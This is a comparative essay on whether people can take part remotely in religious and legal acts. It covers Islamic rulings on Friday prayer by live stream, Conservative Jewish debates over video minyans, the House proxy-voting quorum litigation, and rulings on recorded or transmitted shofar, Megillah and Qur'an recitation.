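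The Saudi scholar Ibn Uthaymin gave the majority view in a ruling that IslamQA reproduces. He held that congregational prayer requires people to be together in one place, in connected rows, and that a broadcast provides neither. The Saudi committee for fatwas applied this even to loudspeakers, ruling that villagers may not use them to follow the mosque's prayer from home, whether their houses are in front of the imam or behind him. It made no exception for the sick, reasoning that they are already excused from going to the mosque.

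Jurists disagree about how far a congregation can stretch. Hanafi jurists allow a gap in a row of worshippers if fewer than nine people could stand in it. According to Abdul Wahid, Hanbali jurists require a follower in the open to see the imam's back, even if he can hear him. The Shafi'i school sets a limit of about 300 cubits when the follower is outside the mosque. Abdul Wahid converts this to 183.6 metres, and American jurists to about 500 feet, or 152 metres. Malaysia's Mufti of the Federal Territories explains that the distance is measured from the outer edge of the mosque, not from the last row inside. A follower outside must also be able to see the imam, or someone who sees him, and to reach the imam without turning away from Mecca. Inside a mosque the distance does not matter.

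Most jurists who considered live streams kept these rules, which predate electricity, even though the pandemic gave them a reason to relax them. The Malaysian mufti declared Friday prayer by live stream invalid and told people under lockdown to pray the noon prayer at home. A committee of the Assembly of Muslim Jurists of America (AMJA) reached the same conclusion in *A statement regarding the ruling on praying Jumuah through broadcast*. It allowed an imam to preach to as few as three people and stream the sermon for everyone else's benefit. When the prayer began, those at home were to pray four cycles, alone or as a family led by one member.

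AMJA also worried that a stream can cut out or lag, so that viewers see the imam bow after he has already done so. The Al-Salam Institute's *Two Contemporary Issues in Congregational Prayer* noted that if an imam forgets a verse or a movement, someone behind him can alert him, and everyone then makes the correcting prostrations with him. Viewers of a broadcast can't alert him. A video call with open microphones might solve that problem, and a faster connection might solve AMJA's, but the institute held that even perfectly reliable technology could not replace the "mutual presence of imam and followers".

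Two fatwas that Jordan's Iftaa' Department issued in February 2026 show that the screen itself matters little. *Islamic Ruling on Prayer Performed while Following an Imam* (2026) addressed whether a woman who follows a televised imam prays validly and earns the reward of congregational prayer. *Islamic Ruling on the Prayer of the Individual Following the Imam* (2026), issued two days later, considered the same question for worshippers in general. Both held that the prayer is invalid if the imam is in a distant place but valid if the follower is in the same mosque, so a worshipper in a mosque's basement may rely on a television. Neither fatwa mentions Friday prayer by name, though Friday prayer shares this condition.

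### A family two streets away

Suppose a couple and their adult son live two streets from a mosque and watch its Friday service on a live stream. They hear the whole sermon, stand in a row in front of the screen and follow the imam's movements.

The neighbours following the stream meet al-Ghumari's conditions of time and company, so for him, whether their prayer is valid depends on which side of the mosque they live. If their house is on the side away from Mecca, they are behind the imam and their prayer is valid. If it is on the side towards Mecca, they are in front of him and their prayer is invalid. Even a household hundreds of miles away could qualify if it is behind the imam.

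Most jurists would reject the prayer on either side. The house may well be within 300 cubits of the mosque's outer wall, as the Shafi'i school requires, but the family probably fails the school's other conditions because walls and buildings block their view of the imam and their way to him. Ibn Uthaymin would add that the rows are not connected. The Saudi ruling on loudspeakers covers almost the same situation, with sound instead of video.

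If the mosque overflowed and connected rows of worshippers filled both streets up to the family's front door, the family could stand in the last row and join the prayer with the technology they already have. On an ordinary Friday, the husband and son should walk to the mosque if they are healthy. The wife may stay home and listen to the sermon, but she should pray the noon prayer instead of following the imam on the screen.

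### What each rule protects

The rulings differ most in what the leader and the distant person have to share.

| Act | What a person at home can receive | What they must share with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, according to Pius XII | Spiritual benefit, without fulfilling the duty | The place |
| Papal blessing, under the Apostolic Penitentiary's manual | The full indulgence, on the usual conditions | The time |
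| Communion, in the Methodist trial | Communion, for now | The time |
| Friday prayer, according to al-Ghumari | A valid Friday prayer | The time, and a position behind the imam |
| Friday prayer, according to most jurists | The sermon only | The time and the place |

The need for physical elements only partly explains why some religious institutions require people to attend in person. Bread and wine can't be broadcast, so Methodists have to decide whether a minister's prayer in one building can make a sacrament of the bread in another. But Catholic ministers already carry consecrated bread to the sick, who receive Communion without having attended Mass, so the Catholic duty to attend must concern more than the bread. Islamic prayer uses no comparable physical element, yet most Muslim jurists insist on a shared place at least as firmly as Catholics do.

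Those jurists protect the gathering. AMJA wrote that God's purpose in the Friday prayer is to have people assemble in one place. On that view, someone who follows from a distance doesn't fulfill that purpose, however well he can hear. Al-Ghumari protects the connection between the preacher and each listener, which a radio can carry, and keeps only a token of the gathering by requiring one companion. The Methodists believe that people can gather electronically, so they insist on a live service. The Pontifical Council wanted both the sacrament and the community to be physical, and thought that online religious experience was insufficient without contact with other believers. Jewish authorities also treat the gathering as separate from hearing the prayers in their rulings on the minyan.

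### Would anyone still come?

Ibn Uthaymin's second reason for his ruling was that, if broadcasts counted, anyone could pray all five daily prayers at home, and the Friday prayer too. The Malaysian mufti takes a version of this argument from a commentary by al-Damiri, a fourteenth-century Egyptian jurist. Al-Damiri argued that if it were enough to know what the imam was doing, the command to go to the mosque would lose its force, and people would follow the imam from their houses and markets.

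Al-Damiri's argument is about how to read a command. An interpretation that leaves the command with nothing to require is probably wrong, even if every mosque stayed full. AMJA used the same thought to make a prediction, fearing that people who prayed at home during the pandemic would carry on afterwards and that the Friday prayer would lose the reverence due to it. Abdul Wahid reports that the Indonesian scholar Quraish Shihab listed empty mosques and the loss of meetings between worshippers among the reasons other scholars gave for rejecting al-Ghumari's view.

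Al-Ghumari would presumably answer that people still earn merit by walking to the mosque and praying in company, so the devout would keep coming. That answers the prediction about attendance better than it answers al-Damiri. If merit is the only reason left to go, going has become optional, but the verse about leaving one's trade reads like an order to go.

The argument that broadcasts would empty places of worship is weaker for people who could not attend anyway, such as a bedridden man. The Catholic rule on papal blessings reflects this by limiting the broadcast indulgence to people with a reasonable cause for absence. The Saudi committee saw no need for such an exception because the sick have no duty to attend. But some people want to take part even when they don't have to, as the question in Jordan about the reward for a woman's prayer suggests. To refuse them, jurists have to rely on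 the rule that a congregation must share one place.

Others expect online worship to bring people in. The Pontifical Council hoped it would attract them to a fuller religious life, and asked pastors to plan how to lead them "from cyberspace to true community". The Methodist trial gives some support to AMJA's fear that a temporary permission would last. The trial was due to end in 2024, then in 2026, and now runs until the Conference of 2027, which may make it permanent. But the Methodists extended it deliberately, and some see it as a way to include people who were never in the building on a Sunday.

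## Can people who are apart form a quorum?

A person following a broadcast service is trying to join an existing assembly, but without a quorum there is no assembly to join. Jewish law has addressed this problem in the most detail. A congregation one person short of a minyan must leave out several central prayers, including the kaddish that mourners come to recite. America's Conservative rabbis considered in 2001, 2020 and 2021 whether someone on a screen can count as the missing person, and their law committee now has official positions that contradict each other. American judges have disagreed about a similar question, which arose when the House of Representatives counted absent members towards its quorum during the pandemic.

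### The Passover lamb and the face at the window

Reisner based his 2001 responsum on the Shulhan Arukh, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code of Jewish law. Karo ruled that the ten people in a minyan, and the person leading them, must be in one place. Someone in the doorway is outside if he stands beyond where the inner face of the door would be when closed. Ten people divided between the synagogue and its courtyard are not a minyan, though a leader standing in the entrance can join the two groups. Someone outside who shows his face at a window counts, but someone on the roof does not.

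The rule goes back to the Passover lamb, which Exodus requires people to eat "in one house". The Mishnah, the earliest rabbinic code, defines where a house ends at its doors and windows. In the Talmud, Rav Yehudah says in the name of his teacher, Rav, that the same applies to prayer. Reisner found the comparison significant because no technology could let people in different cities share one lamb. If prayer follows the same rule, the ten must also be physically together.

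Another Talmudic rabbi, Yehoshua ben Levi, seems to disagree. He taught that even an iron partition does not separate the people of Israel from their Father in heaven. Medieval commentators reconciled the two rabbis by separating three things a person might want to do:

- **Make up the quorum.** The person must be in the same place as the others. Both rabbis accept this.
- **Fulfil a personal duty that needs no quorum**, such as hearing the ram's horn. Both rabbis let a person do this from outside.
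- **Respond to prayers that need a quorum**, once ten people have gathered. Rav would not let an outsider respond, but Yehoshua ben Levi would, and the law follows him.

This division is the basis of Reisner's rule that people elsewhere may join a minyan but not form one. Those joining remotely had to hear the ten live, which ruled out email and chat rooms. They also had to pray at the proper time for their own location, so they could not fulfill a morning duty before dawn by connecting to another continent. Reisner discouraged mourners from searching the internet for extra chances to say kaddish.

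A Talmudic rule about meals that looked like a precedent for counting people at a distance applies to a group of three but not to a group of ten, the number a minyan needs. If three people eat together and one goes to the market, the other two may call to him and count him for the invitation to grace, as long as he answers. When ten have eaten together, the missing person must come back, because a group of ten mentions God's name in the invitation.

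### An impure visitor to the Temple

Ancient rabbis had not ruled on video calls, and Reisner could imagine a community held together by sight and sound alone, so he asked why the rabbis had required a quorum. Someone who praises God without a group does no harm, so he concluded that they had reserved certain prayers for groups of ten to make people gather. On this view, letting ten people recite those prayers from ten houses would give them the reward for gathering without requiring them to gather.

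A thought experiment did most to convince Reisner. Suppose that the Temple in Jerusalem stood again, and that a ritually impure man, who may not enter it, deliberately appeared there by electronic link. Would he be guilty of trespass and owe a sacrifice? Reisner admitted that the idea seems silly. But if worshippers on the Temple Mount counted the same man as their tenth, they would be treating him as present there, and it is hard to see why he would count as present for prayer but not under the purity laws.

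Reisner conceded that an image might be real enough for rabbinic law, which governs prayer, but not for biblical law, which governs the Temple. He rejected this distinction mainly because Rav had tied the quorum for prayer to the Passover lamb, which is a biblical matter.

The thought experiment works against anyone who believes that a person is either present or absent for all purposes, but it has less force if presence depends on the act. Purity laws keep certain bodies out of a holy place, and a video link brings no body in. A quorum might exist for a different reason, such as letting people pray with one another, so the same link could count as presence for a quorum but not under purity laws. Reisner's account of why the rabbis required a quorum is the stronger argument because it identifies something that a scattered group would lack.

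### The emergency guidance of 2020

Dorff and Barmash (2020), the chair and co-chair of the Conservative law committee, sent their colleagues *CJLS Guidance for Remote Minyanim in a time of COVID-19* on 17 March 2020, as synagogues were closing. They reported that most committee members wanted to keep Reisner's rule even in the crisis. Congregations could still pray together online without the prayers that require ten people. Rabbis were to reassure mourners that they were meeting their obligations and should not feel guilty about missing the kaddish.

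A minority of the committee would have counted ten people in different places as a minyan if they could all see and hear each other and answer "amen". They relied on the rule that a person who shows his face at the window counts, and on Rabbi Yitzhak Zilberstein, who had allowed people scattered across a field to form a minyan for the mourner's kaddish because they could see each other. Some of them would allow every prayer that needs ten, while others would allow only the mourner's kaddish, which is not in the Mishnah's list of such prayers.

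The permission applied only where meeting in a group of ten was forbidden or unsafe for weeks at a time, and where the authorities had ordered or advised most synagogues to close. Dorff and Barmash also stressed that their letter was not an official responsum. The Forward's headline, *Conservative Movement leaders say virtual minyans are permissible during 'crisis situation'*, gave only the lenient view.

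In August the committee went further and voted fifteen to none, with one abstention, to approve a responsum by Barmash that let mourners say kaddish with a remote minyan while the pandemic lasted. Fine (2021) recounts this history in *A Minyan Is Constituted in Person* and argues that the permission should end with the emergency.

### Is it enough to be seen?

By the summer of 2021, many congregations had been meeting on Zoom for over a year, and some wanted to continue. Heller offered them a legal basis in *Counting a Minyan via Video Conference* (2021). He accepted that most sources require people to be in the same place, but found other authorities who ask whether people can see each other.

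An earlier authority had held that a person outside must put his head through the window to count toward the quorum, which would place part of him in the building. Karo wrote only that he must show his face, and Heller took this to mean that being visible is enough. In a note on the same passage, Reisner had argued from Karo's own commentary that the man had stuck his face in the window and was therefore inside. The rule might extend to a screen if the man counts because the others can see him, but not if he counts because his head is indoors.

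Heller's best precedent is a ruling by Chaim David Azulai, an eighteenth-century rabbi, about ten Jews whom the authorities had quarantined, six in one building and four in another. Azulai ruled that the four could stand outside the door of the six and complete the quorum of ten, since they could see each other and had no way to come closer. Otherwise they would spend forty days without public prayer.

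Hearing, by contrast, has never been enough. During the Holocaust, Rabbi Ephraim Oshry ruled on young men in a Lithuanian ghetto who hid behind the ark of a synagogue to avoid being seized for forced labour. They could hear the service and take part in it, but could not count towards the ten because nobody could see them. The Talmud describes worshippers who could see but not hear, in a synagogue in Alexandria so large that someone waved flags to tell those at a distance when to say "amen". Heller argues that sight matters because people can count a group by looking at it but can tell only a few voices apart. This is plausible, though he notes that a blind person presumably counts too, so the test must be whether others can see the person.

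Heller also argued from changes in ordinary life. Some Conservative rabbis had counted women in the minyan on the grounds that women were now full members of society and no longer belonged in the legal category where earlier rabbis had put them. Similarly, if people now hold business meetings, examinations and binding votes by video, someone on a screen may belong in the category of people who are present. Heller tested this against three purposes that the sources give for a minyan. A video gathering can easily make an act public. It is harder to say whether it honours God as much as a physical gathering or lets people feel the divine presence, and he left that partly to experience.

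Before the pandemic, his own congregation's daily minyan fell short of a quorum as often as several times a month. Online it fell short once in fifteen months and often drew more than twenty households. Some who joined had not been praying every day before, even on their own. A husband and wife took part regularly from her hospital room in the last months of her life.

The attendance figures show that people will come to an online minyan when they cannot go anywhere else. They are weaker evidence about ordinary times, when people have work and could go to the synagogue instead. Heller also cites a survey by a New York synagogue in early 2021, in which older members were much more likely to want online programmes to continue and younger ones were keener to return in person. One would expect the opposite if people who grew up with video calls had stopped caring about the difference between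 meeting online and in person.

Illness is a strong reason to let people join, but Reisner's rule already allows that. Counting a patient towards the ten matters only when fewer than ten people are at the synagogue, so the argument for it is about small congregations. The visibility test can also exclude the people it is meant to help. The woman in the hospital did not want the others to see her weakened, and she could not have counted with her camera off.

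### Fine's reply

In March 2020 Fine had been more permissive about online minyans than the lenient members of the committee, counting people he could hear but not see. When his turn came to read from the Torah, he read alone in an empty sanctuary. But he thought the sources justified these practices only during an emergency.

Fine read Heller's precedents as extending the boundaries of a single room. The neighbour at the window and the men outside the quarantine door were all close enough to see or hear each other directly, and none of the sources covers people in different towns. The texts probably support Fine's reading better, and Heller himself calls the visual test a minority view, to be relied on in pressing circumstances.

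Heller and Fine disagree about what counts as a pressing circumstance (*she'at hadehak*, literally "a pressing hour"). Heller would apply the term to a congregation that cannot regularly assemble ten people. Fine thinks the circumstance must be temporary, such as a flood in the synagogue or a snowstorm. A constant shortage of people is not temporary, and if a rabbi may open a Zoom link for that reason, other rabbis will face pressure to do so whenever attendance is poor.

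Fine's example is the custom of opening the ark, the cabinet that holds the Torah scrolls, to count it as the tenth member of the minyan. One rabbi in the Talmud proposed it and another asked, "Is the ark a person?" Later congregations counted a boy below the age of majority instead, sometimes with a book of the Torah in his hands. Fine's father, also a rabbi, refused to allow this. He said it might make sense in a village with only ten Jewish men, but where plenty of Jews stay at home it reduces the minyan from ten to nine.

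Online prayer also sounds different. On most calls the leader sings and everyone else is muted. Fine retells a Hasidic story about a cantor who died and told the heavenly court that he could not sing well without his bass singer, so the court waited until the bass died too. Heller explains that singing together online is hard because a delay of 15 to 25 milliseconds makes singers sound out of time, and ordinary connections often take 50 to 100. He has come to like the muddle, which reminds him of a small synagogue where everyone prays at their own pace.

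Fine supports an idea from another committee member, Robert Scheinberg, that small congregations could link to a larger one with ten people in the room and join its prayers. This uses Reisner's distinction as he intended, and it would meet most of the needs that Heller describes. It would not satisfy a congregation that wants its own minyan, and Heller worries that it may not always be practical.

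### How both answers became official

The committee voted on the two papers on 23 July 2021. Fine's passed by twelve votes to six with one abstention. Heller had set out three options, each with its own vote:

| Heller's option | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A video minyan may recite the mourner's kaddish only | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| 2. One person on video may be the tenth, where a congregation already makes up for a missing tenth in other ways | 11 | 7 | 3 |
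| 3. A video or mixed group may do everything that needs a minyan | 9 | 10 | 2 |

The paper describes the last result in words as nine in favour and nine opposed, but it names ten opponents.

The third option still counts as approved. According to the Rabbinical Assembly's *Committee on Jewish Law & Standards*, the committee has twenty-five voting rabbis, and a paper passes if at least six vote for it. Every approved paper is an official position of the movement, so local rabbis can choose between conflicting papers. A defence of the system published by the Rabbinical Assembly calls this a "modified majoritarian principle", because a view can be authoritative without a majority or even a plurality.

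JTA's *What the Conservative rulings on homosexuality really mean* reports that the committee had earlier used this rule to adopt a paper with only six votes. Two other papers failed with seven because they were *takanot*, a category of ruling that requires an absolute majority.

Under these rules, a rabbi can vote for a paper because colleagues should be free to follow it, even if that rabbi would not. Nine of the twelve rabbis who supported Fine's paper, including Reisner, also voted for Heller's first option, and Dorff voted for Fine's paper and all three options. The record even lists Fine as supporting the third option, which may reflect his view in 2020 that a remote group is either a minyan for every purpose or not one at all. The votes therefore don't reliably measure how many rabbis think a video minyan is valid, but they do show that allowing kaddish had much wider support than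 allowing everything.

### Reform and Orthodox rabbis

The Reform movement's committee took up the same question on 18 March in CCAR's *Virtual Minyan in Time of COVID-19 Emergency* (2020). Friedman, Apothaker and colleagues cited the Passover passage, Karo's rule about one place and, as a supporting precedent, Reisner. They also cited a law from Maimonides, the twelfth-century jurist, that lets a court suspend a rule temporarily when the times require it. Those sources fit a short-term exception better than a new definition of the minyan. The committee also referred to an older Reform responsum on services with fewer than ten people, which suggests that Reform congregations had already treated the number itself as open to discussion.

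Orthodox guidance from the same month was stricter. 5 Towns Central (2020), a news site for Jewish communities on Long Island, told readers that ten men in separate places cannot make a minyan over Zoom, but that they could use it to pray at the same time, which would help them concentrate and feel united. According to COLlive's *6 halachic questions and answers on missing shul*, a service of the Crown Heights rabbinical court in Brooklyn allowed people to answer the kaddish by telephone but not through the website that carried the same prayers, because the web stream ran slightly behind.

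According to Heller, many Israeli authorities allowed "balcony minyans", in which neighbours prayed from their own balconies within sight of each other. A public road between two groups can break the connection, but in Jewish law the public space of a road reaches only ten handbreadths above the ground, so neighbours on upper floors could look across it. These rulings accept sight as a link between separate homes, as long as people see each other with their own eyes. The Catholic manuals similarly defined moral presence by the range of an unaided voice. Heller also mentions a news report that two Israeli rabbis, Eliezer Melamed and Benjamin Lau, would allow a virtual minyan for the mourner's kaddish.

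### Nine in the room and one on the screen

Nine men are at a synagogue on a Tuesday morning, and one of them is mourning his father. A tenth man is at home after an operation but appears on a large screen, where everyone can see and hear him. No public emergency is in force. Orthodox congregations count only men toward the quorum, while Conservative ones may also count women.

| Position | Does he make the tenth? | What the group may do |
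|---|---|---|
| Reisner | No | Pray without the parts that need ten |
| Fine | No, unless the rabbi finds a temporary emergency | The same |
| The lenient view in Dorff and Barmash | No, because the synagogue is open | The same |
| Heller, option 1 | For one purpose | Recite the mourner's kaddish |
| Heller, option 2 | Yes, if the congregation already has ways to make up for a missing tenth | Hold a service with a minyan |
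| Heller, option 3 | Yes | Hold the full service, with the Torah scroll and its reader in the same place |
| 5 Towns Central | No | Pray without the parts that need ten |

Heller's three answers also assume that the congregation has a pressing need, which for him could include regularly failing to find ten people. The Reform sources suggest that people who are apart cannot form a quorum on an ordinary Tuesday if the congregation insists on ten, but a congregation that holds services with fewer may begin anyway.

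If another man then joins the nine in the room, they make a minyan without counting the patient on the screen. Under Reisner's rule, the patient may now respond to every prayer and, if he is a mourner, recite the kaddish along with the mourner in the room. He may do so because there is now a minyan for him to join, even though his location and connection are the same as before.

Suppose instead that nobody arrives, but the patient feels well enough to be driven to the synagogue. He is too weak for the stairs, so he waits outside and shows his face at the window. Karo would count him toward the quorum. If he stayed at home and switched off his camera, he would fail even Heller's broadest test, although the others could still hear him just as well.

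### Proxies in the House of Representatives

The United States Constitution makes a majority of each house of Congress the quorum for doing business. In 2020 the House of Representatives let members who stayed away because of the pandemic authorise a colleague to vote for them, and it counted those absent members towards the quorum. In December 2022 the House passed a $1.7 trillion spending bill with more than half of the votes cast by proxy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fifth Circuit grills DOJ on legality of House's pandemic-era proxy voting policy* (2026). According to the panel opinion reproduced by FindLaw, the member in the chair declared a quorum on the basis that proxies counted.

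The bill included the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to accommodate pregnant employees. Texas sued, arguing that the House had lacked a quorum and so had never validly passed the bill. In February 2024 a federal court in Lubbock agreed and barred the government from enforcing the Act against Texas (Texas Tribune, *Federal judge rules against pregnant workers in win for Paxton*, 2024).

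A panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision two to one in August 2025. In the panel's opinion, Graves (2025) reasoned that the clause exists to protect majority rule, and that proxy voting served this purpose by letting more members take part (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). He found nothing in the clause's text or history that required members to be physically present.

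The full court set his ruling aside five months later, in January 2026, and agreed to rehear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026). On 20 November 2026, nine of the seventeen judges sided with Texas. Wilson (2026), who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote for them that "proxy presence" does not count. He relied on the wording of the clause, unbroken practice since the country's founding, and a Supreme Court decision more than 125 years old.

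The judges also disputed whether they could examine the question. Under the enrolled-bill rule, courts treat a bill as validly passed if both houses have certified it. The majority held that the rule did not apply because nobody disputed the facts of the vote. Judge Haynes dissented because she thought the court should not overrule the House in this area, so the nine-to-eight vote does not show exactly how many judges think proxies can form a quorum. Williams (2026) reported in *Pregnant workers could lose workplace protections after appeals court strikes down law* that the court had struck down the Act, but the injunction that Texas won in 2024 protects only Texas.

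A House proxy differs from a video minyan because a colleague acts for the absent member, who does not have to watch, listen or reply. Even under Heller's third option, the absent member would not count, because nobody can see them. A ruling against proxies therefore does not settle whether a representative on a live video link would be present, although judges who rely on unbroken practice would probably say no.

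Graves and Fine both argued from the purpose of a quorum, but they reached opposite results because they had different purposes in mind. A quorum meant to stop a minority from acting for everyone requires only that a majority have a say, which members can have by proxy. Neither a proxy nor a screen is enough if the purpose is to bring people together. Congress may need its quorum for both reasons, since members who meet can also persuade each other before they vote.

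Mistakes about a quorum also have different consequences in prayer and in legislation. Heller observes that if mourners say kaddish without a proper minyan, the worst result is that the prayer lacks its intended spiritual effect, because it contains no blessing that they could recite in vain. When the House acts without a proper quorum, people outside the House can lose legal rights. Nearly four years after the House passed a law under its now-defunct proxy rule, the courts were still deciding whether pregnant workers could rely on that law.

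## Does a recorded voice or an artificial being count?

Everyone in the dispute over video minyans agreed that the face on the screen belonged to a person. Jewish and Muslim jurists have also ruled on sacred words and sounds heard from an echo, a parrot, a loudspeaker or a wax cylinder, and a few rabbis have considered an artificial man. They had to decide whether the sound must come from a mind, and whether that mind must be active while the listener hears it.

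### The ram's horn in the pit

At the Jewish new year, Jews must hear someone blow a shofar, a ram's horn. On the festival of Purim they must hear the Megillah, the scroll of Esther. One person can read for others, because Jewish law treats attentive listening as equivalent to reciting. The Mishnah rules that if someone blows a shofar into a pit, a cistern or a large jar, a listener fulfills the duty only if they hear the horn itself rather than just an echo (translated in Kurtz 2024, *Unpacking the Iggerot*).

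The Mishnah gives no reason why hearing an echo does not count. An echo is second-hand, less clear than the original and slightly late. Sound from a good telephone line is also second-hand, but it is clear and not delayed. UTJ, a traditionalist Jewish organisation, argues that the Hebrew word translated as "echo" may mean something else, so the passage cannot show that the rabbis rejected all reproduced sound.

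Most rabbis who considered the telephone before the Second World War accepted it for at least some duties. *A Global Response to the Telephone* (Fox, 2020) describes three. Yaakov Moshe Toledano, in Cairo, allowed people to hear even the shofar by telephone. Aaron Milevsky, in Montevideo, excluded the shofar but decided to read the Megillah on the radio. Aryeh Tzvi Frummer, in Poland, accepted the telephone but not the gramophone, because a person on the telephone is saying the blessing as the listener hears it.

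Ben Zion Uziel disagreed. According to Fox's *Opposition to the Phone*, he thought that a telephone gathers only the echo of a voice, and that people may answer "amen" only to a person who has both intellect and the religious duty in question. Eliezer Waldenberg supported him in 1942. He argued that since an adult cannot fulfil a duty by listening to a child read, an adult certainly cannot do so by listening to an "inanimate device". But in his example the child is the reader, whereas a radio transmits an adult's reading. The argument works only if the equipment breaks the link between that adult and the sound. Waldenberg later became more lenient.

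### A voice or a membrane?

In 1948 Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a Jerusalem authority who had studied how microphones work, argued that someone listening through a loudspeaker hears its membrane and not the shofar or the reader, even if the sound matches the original exactly. The microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, and the membrane then vibrates to make new sound waves (Fox (2020), in *Rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach*). Sefaria's *Fulfilling Mitzvot Through Electronic Hearing Devices* reports that he likened blowing a shofar over a sound system to pressing a computer button that makes a shofar noise.

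Auerbach wrote that he was sorry that the same reasoning applied to hearing aids. By his reasoning, people who can hear the Megillah only with a hearing aid would not fulfil the duty, so they could not say the blessing over it. Fox notes that many later rabbis repeat Auerbach's principle but hesitate to apply it to hearing aids.

After the ruling was in print, Auerbach discussed it with Avraham Karelitz, known as the Hazon Ish, who thought the matter less simple. Karelitz suggested that perhaps this counts as hearing the person speaking directly, because that person creates the sound and the listener hears it at once. Auerbach inferred that, on this view, an echo would not count because it arrives late. He added that he did not understand the idea.

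Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, developed a similar idea when a rabbi in Vancouver asked whether a microphone was like the pit. He thought not, because a pit weakens the sound and a microphone strengthens it. He worried instead that the machine might be doing the reading, and a machine has no duty to read. He answered that even ordinary hearing depends on a relay, since the air that reaches the listener's ear is not the air that moved in the speaker's throat. If that relay does not break the link, one more step need not break it either. Auerbach's theory gives no good reason why air preserves a voice and a wire does not.

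Moshe Sternbuch objected that Feinstein's argument would also let people listen to a recording of the Megillah made twenty years ago, since that sound also goes back to a reader through a series of physical steps. One defence, which Kurtz takes from Pesach Eliyahu Falk, is that Jewish law goes by what people perceive, so it may ignore what happens inside a loudspeaker just as it ignores microbes in drinking water. Asher Weiss also relies on perception, according to Yeshivat Har Etzion, an Israeli academy. But a good recording sounds the same as a live broadcast, so to exclude recordings, defenders of the microphone must also require that the reader be reading at that moment.

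Reisner held that all authorities reject recordings, because the sound continues after its source has stopped. When a colleague worried that listeners might mistake a recording for a live broadcast, Reisner said the listeners were responsible for checking. He also explained that both the performer and the listener must intend the act to count, but that the law presumes a prayer leader intends it for everyone who hears, including strangers outside. This requirement alone would not exclude recordings, because a reader in a studio could intend to read for future listeners in the same way.

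Feinstein was never fully confident in his own argument. In 1980 he advised a seminary in Israel to hold two smaller Megillah readings rather than use a microphone, even if the students had to wait. Yet he let a woman in hospital listen by telephone because she had no other way to hear it. Sefaria's survey reports that most contemporary authorities side with Auerbach, while Yeshivat Har Etzion thinks that just as many at least entertain Feinstein's view.

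Conservative rabbis have been more permissive than Feinstein. According to Heller, their law committee treats electronically transmitted sound like sound heard through the air, with the shofar as a possible exception. Reisner had reported that the committee allowed the shofar too, though one member warned that distortion might invalidate the sound.

### Parrots, echoes and wax cylinders

Certain verses of the Qur'an call for a prostration from whoever recites or hears them. The Hanafi school of law makes this a duty, and most other jurists recommend it. The medieval Hanafi jurist al-Kasani ruled that a parrot's words and an echo do not count as recitation. He also excluded a verse recited by an insane person, "for he is not competent to judge for himself" (translated in ibn Adam, 2004, *Sajdah Tilawah due to Listening on Audio Recording*). According to Azam's *Is Prostration Necessary if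 One Hears the Recording of a Verse*, the Hanafi school requires the reciter to be at least a child old enough to understand what he or she is doing.

Karamali, a Muslim teacher, explains that recitation requires an intention to say the words. Accurate pronunciation is not enough, since a parrot might pronounce a verse better than a child. People who talk in their sleep have minds, but their words do not count as recitation because they do not intend to say them.

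According to Islamweb, the schools differ over who can recite. Malikis and Hanbalis require someone eligible to lead prayer. Shafi'is accept a child or an unbeliever, but not someone asleep or drunk. For Shafi'is, then, the reciter has to speak deliberately but need not share the listener's faith. Uziel, by contrast, required a speaker bound by the same commandments as the listener.

When the phonograph arrived, jurists applied these rules to it. *Written in Wax* (Witkam, 2018) describes a fatwa that Sayyid Uthman issued in Batavia, now Jakarta, in 1899. Uthman held that people earn no religious reward by listening to a recorded Qur'an, because the sound does not come from a human mouth. A mufti in Singapore disagreed and thought that listeners did earn a reward and should also prostrate.

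Abdallah al-Zawawi, a scholar from Mecca, took a position between them in 1908. He wrote that a machine, like a sleeping reciter, has no intention, so its recitation does not require anyone to prostrate. But he held that a person who listens attentively earns the reward, whether the reciter is a Muslim, an unbeliever, an angel or a jinn.

Al-Zawawi also ruled that Muslims must treat the cylinder with the respect due to a written Qur'an and must not touch it when ritually impure. He considered its grooves a more natural kind of writing than ink, because the reciter's voice had cut them and they reproduced his recitation without a copyist's mistakes.

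Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, who later rejected Friday prayer by radio, was more favourable to the phonograph. He thought the machine differed from a live reciter only in lacking intelligence, and he recalled that Moses heard God's word from burning wood. The comparison is good evidence that sacred words remain sacred when they come from an object, but weaker evidence about duties to a recording, because in the story God was speaking at that moment.

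If a machine's sound does not count as a person's voice, prohibitions may not apply to it, and it may also fail to fulfil duties. Uthman allowed men to listen to a recording of an unrelated woman singing unless it aroused lust, and compared this to seeing her shadow or reflection. Kurtz reports that Auerbach also did not consider a woman's singing inherently forbidden when it came through a microphone or from a recording.

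Many later muftis treat a recording like a parrot's recitation. Al-Muslih (2007) adds that a recording only reports an earlier recitation, and that the reciter is not prostrating when the listener hears it. Ibn Adam holds that a live broadcast does create the duty, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about echoes. An answer on IslamQA explains that an echoed verse reaches the listener from the mountains and not from a human being. By that reasoning, a verse heard from a radio's loudspeaker should not create the duty either.

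The Mufti of the Federal Territories in Malaysia does not clearly distinguish live from recorded sound. *Al-Kafi #1293* recommends prostration after a verse heard on radio or television "in any situation". It relies on the Egyptian mufti Hassanein Makhlouf, who compared a broadcast reciter to someone behind a wall. Makhlouf had refused to let villagers follow Friday prayer by radio, but the two rulings are consistent because the prostration requires a reciter but not a congregation. His comparison involves a living reciter, however, and the Malaysian questioner had also asked about playing the Qur'an on a laptop.

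The same office takes a similar view of the call to prayer, which Muslims answer by repeating the caller's words. In *Al-Kafi #1402* it quotes the scholar Abdul Karim Khudhair, who regards a live broadcast as a real call but says that with a recording the caller is "not there". The office still prefers that people answer both, partly because both remind them to pray, which doesn't require a live caller.

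### Where the traditions draw the line

| Sound | Origin | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Megillah by microphone or telephone | Transmission | Possibly valid for Feinstein, invalid for Auerbach |
| Verse of prostration on live radio | Transmission | Creates the duty, according to ibn Adam |
| Echo of a live voice or horn | Transmission | Fails in both traditions |
| Recorded Megillah | Reproduction | Invalid, according to Reisner |
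| Recorded verse of prostration | Reproduction | No prostration for al-Zawawi; recommended by the Singapore mufti |
| Recorded call to prayer | Reproduction | Not a real call for Khudhair; the Malaysian mufti advises answering it |
| Parrot reciting a verse | Unclear | Creates no duty, according to al-Kasani |
| Computer making a shofar noise | Generation | Invalid for Auerbach |

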